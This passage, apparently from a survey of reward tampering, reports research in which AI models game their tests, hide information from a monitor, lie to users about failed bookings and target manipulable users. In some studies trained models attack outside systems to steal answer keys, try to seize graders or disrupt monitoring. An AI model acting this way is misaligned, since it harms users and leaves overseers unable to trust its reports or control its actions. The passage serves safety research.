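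| Therapy | to encourage violence, theft or drug use | the users already wanted to do it |
| Booking travel | to claim that a failed booking had succeeded | the users couldn't see the error |
| Advice | to leave out the risks of a harmful act | the users did it, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards |
| Politics | to agree with extreme views | the users held those views |

A corrupt reward MDP describes the therapy and politics settings well if the state records the user and the reply. In these settings, the user's judgement is faulty before the model says anything, and the model only exploits it. In the booking and advice settings, the model changes what the user believes or feels, and the changed user then supplies the rating. A dynamic reward MDP, which Carroll also helped to develop, describes this situation.

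Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users open to manipulation. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harm only when talking to them. This policy earns the highest average rating. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. Good advice for everyone earns an average rating of 0.98, encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, and giving each user what they approve of earns 1. The gain from targeting is small, but the ratings do not penalise it.

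Some of the simulated backgrounds included hints that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, which made this easy. Williams and colleagues report the same result without such hints.

These users are corrupted advisors. Kosoy's theorem about corrupt states assumes that the agent starts in an uncorrupt state, where the advisor is sane, but a conversation with one of these users starts in a corrupt state. The model therefore can't avoid the corruption by staying in its starting state. More ratings from the same users don't help either, because those users make the same mistake each time.

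Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned a subtler form of manipulation that the filter missed.

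No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how many real users would reward harm. It does show that if a small group of users does, an average over all users can hide how the model treats that group.

### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for plans that corrupt feedback over several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the two kinds of training favour the action that maximises

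ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected discounted rewards later

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer makes it without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an overseer scores the service robot's actions in Served by their true Q-values, which are 0.800 for serving, 0.794 for idling and 0.008 for tampering. The immediate reading is 0.8 for all three, so the overseer's scores decide and the robot serves. The readings in Tampered don't affect this choice because they come later.

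Farquhar and colleagues prove the corresponding result with a causal diagram. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has no such incentive beyond the current step, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer judging that step.

They compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both.

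In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its observed reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower observed reward but wrote better code.

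In the second experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then make a decision from the edited version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time. The ordinary model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. It had passed on the nationality through the edited application without alerting the monitor. The MONA model's score stayed about the same after the swap.

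In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality, so the penalty may not have taught it to do so. The researchers think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third environment was a small gridworld with two blocks, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a block going in, so an agent that obstructed the camera could push in both. Doing so increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera, and the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

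#### When approval depends on results

The guarantee no longer holds if the overseer looks at what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used the copy's score as approval for the first step. The model being trained soon learned to pass information about nationality to the copy.

The same would happen to the service robot. If the overseer determines its approval of an action by running a fixed serving policy from there and summing the readings, serving scores 0.8 and tampering scores 0.998. Farquhar and colleagues describe this kind of approval as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

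MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. The therapy setting in Williams and colleagues' experiment has only one reply per conversation, so MONA wouldn't change the incentives there. It should help in the advice setting, where the higher ratings come later.

The method makes the agent safer but also prevents it from learning good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert players until the game was over. They don't recommend the method for current systems. Like decoupled approval, it doesn't deal with traps.

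The programming task also shows how unclear the boundary with tampering can be. The model writes the tests that determine its reward, so choosing easy ones changes the reward process. But writing tests was part of its job, and the grader failed to check whether they covered the problem. The model tampered if the designers count the tests as part of the reward function, but it exploited a badly specified reward for test-writing if they count the tests as part of its work. This classification doesn't change the code, the training or the remedy.

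### Agents that rewrite their own tests

Self-improving agents make this problem harder to avoid. Such an agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, which is the code that runs the model, gives it tools, tests new versions and records their scores. In each round the agent changes its harness, tests the result and decides which version to keep.

Wang and colleagues define harness tampering as an edit that breaks one of seven obligations. For example, a score must measure what it claims to measure, and a record must match the event it describes. This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' reward tampering, because the edit doesn't have to raise the score. An edit that credits a result to the wrong version also counts.

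Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as an auditor to find such edits. They first tested it by inserting pairs of edits, one tampering and one harmless, at the same place in real harness changes. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then ran it on published records from five systems. The last column gives the average number of findings still present in the best agent at the end of a run.

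| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Left in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace rather than its harness, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a borderline case.

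The percentages are probably less exact than they look. A single round can include many edits. If one contained ten harmless edits like those in the test, and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag at least one of them about 48% of the time. Luna also misses a quarter of the real cases, so the true rates could be lower or higher. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings by hand.

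How long the faults last matters more for the formal definitions. In HyperAgents and DGM, edits from the first ten rounds were still active in final agents after 80 to 100 rounds. A corrupt reward MDP can represent this only if the state includes the harness, and one early edit can then make every later state corrupt. A corruption budget handles such long-lasting faults no better. The faults can also accumulate, as in Kosoy's counterexample, where each step does too little damage to be noticed.

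Judging each new version with the code from before the edit, as in current-reward-function optimisation, is a remedy only if developers can separate the code the agent should improve from the code that judges it. In these systems the harness serves as both, and 59% of the findings in HyperAgents concerned evaluation.

The audit doesn't show that tampering made the final agents successful. A faulty edit may stay in a lineage because the agent that inherited it performed well for other reasons. Measuring an exploit's effect requires running the same training with and without it.

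### A free reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran that comparison, although with small gridworld agents instead of language models. The agents had to solve a task that involved a key and a locked door. Besides the reward for success, they received a bonus for satisfying four "needs", which were to see something new, pick up an object, drop one and operate a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5, and the total drive is

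V = Σ over needs of weight · h²

The bonus for a step is the amount by which V falls. Metoyer chose the weights and other settings by automated search. The four chosen weights add up to about 2.56, so V starts at about 2.56 × 0.25 = 0.64, which is also the largest total bonus an agent can collect in one episode.

Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with an extra action that set all the needs to zero, and 20 without it. The search had never included this action.

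| | No reset | Free reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average bonus per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The reset raised the bonus by only 0.045 and ruined the learning. In a separate set of runs, agents trained on the task reward alone did better, at 0.286.

As Metoyer says, this is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms, because the reset changes the quantities that the reward function takes as input. But an analysis of incentives predicts only that the agent will press the button. An optimal agent would press it once, collect the whole bonus and then solve the task for the remaining reward.

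The bonus was supposed to guide agents to the key and the door. After a reset, the needs for picking up, dropping and operating things stay at zero for the rest of the episode, so finding the key no longer earns anything. A random agent presses the button about once in seven steps, so it gets nearly the whole bonus without learning anything useful. Late in training the agents pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than a random agent, so they weren't fixated on it. They seem to have lost the signal that would have taught them the task, though this doesn't explain why they did worse than agents that had never had a bonus.

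Here too, one could call the failure a bad specification, since the designer rewarded a fall in the needs and the agent produced one. It counts as tampering only because the designer meant exploring to lower the needs.

### From cheating to tampering

Training on badly specified rewards can also make a model more willing to tamper. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). It trained language models on coding tasks from its real training environments, and the models that discovered how to cheat later misbehaved in other ways too, according to a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom).

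According to Rogero, the cheating models were much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, was more successful. In terms of a corrupt reward MDP, the instruction brings the true reward closer to the observed one, because the model is now doing what the designers asked for. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it.

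In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this if nobody had made a serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, tried to take over the grader and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. When a test had no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current episode.

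Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, taking over the grader would have been reward tampering, but stealing the answer key was not. The model attempted both, apparently for the same purpose. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since securing the grader does not protect the answer key. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because training on one kind of failure can lead to the other.

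The comparison with the earlier version shows that this training changed the model, but Qi and colleagues only tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to real incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that in one such incident, during a cyber evaluation, the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding the scorer.

Ordinary safety tests can miss all of this. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they mostly do and one in which they cheat less.

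### Telling a reward-seeker from an obedient model

If reward is ambiguous evidence, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue, it is unclear what such models have learned to pursue. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader is right.

In results from METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. These results are weak evidence, though, because a model may treat an instruction as another clue about what the grader wants.

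In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents about the grader. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then face the same choice, and the difference in their behaviour measures how strongly the model follows the grader. A capable model might recognise the test if this information were simply put in the prompt.

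Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
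|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a model trained to cheat will go to great lengths to satisfy a grader.

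The documents may have had side effects. Both sets made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than before, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the documents' repeated discussion of honesty. Comparing the two copies reduces this problem, since both sets discuss honesty. The late version kept its promise more than nine times in ten when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so its good behaviour depended on that belief.

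This is direct evidence against the view that trained models never pursue reward, at least for these versions and tasks. It doesn't settle whether reward is their final aim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, which includes a model that satisfies the grader to protect some other goal. Such a model would behave differently from one whose final aim is reward once the grader had no more power over them, but a test with a grader can't reproduce that situation.

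The tendency is hard to train away for the same reason that it is hard to observe. Where the grader is right, a model that correctly guesses its preferences earns as much reward as one that does what the developers intend, and it earns more where the grader is wrong.
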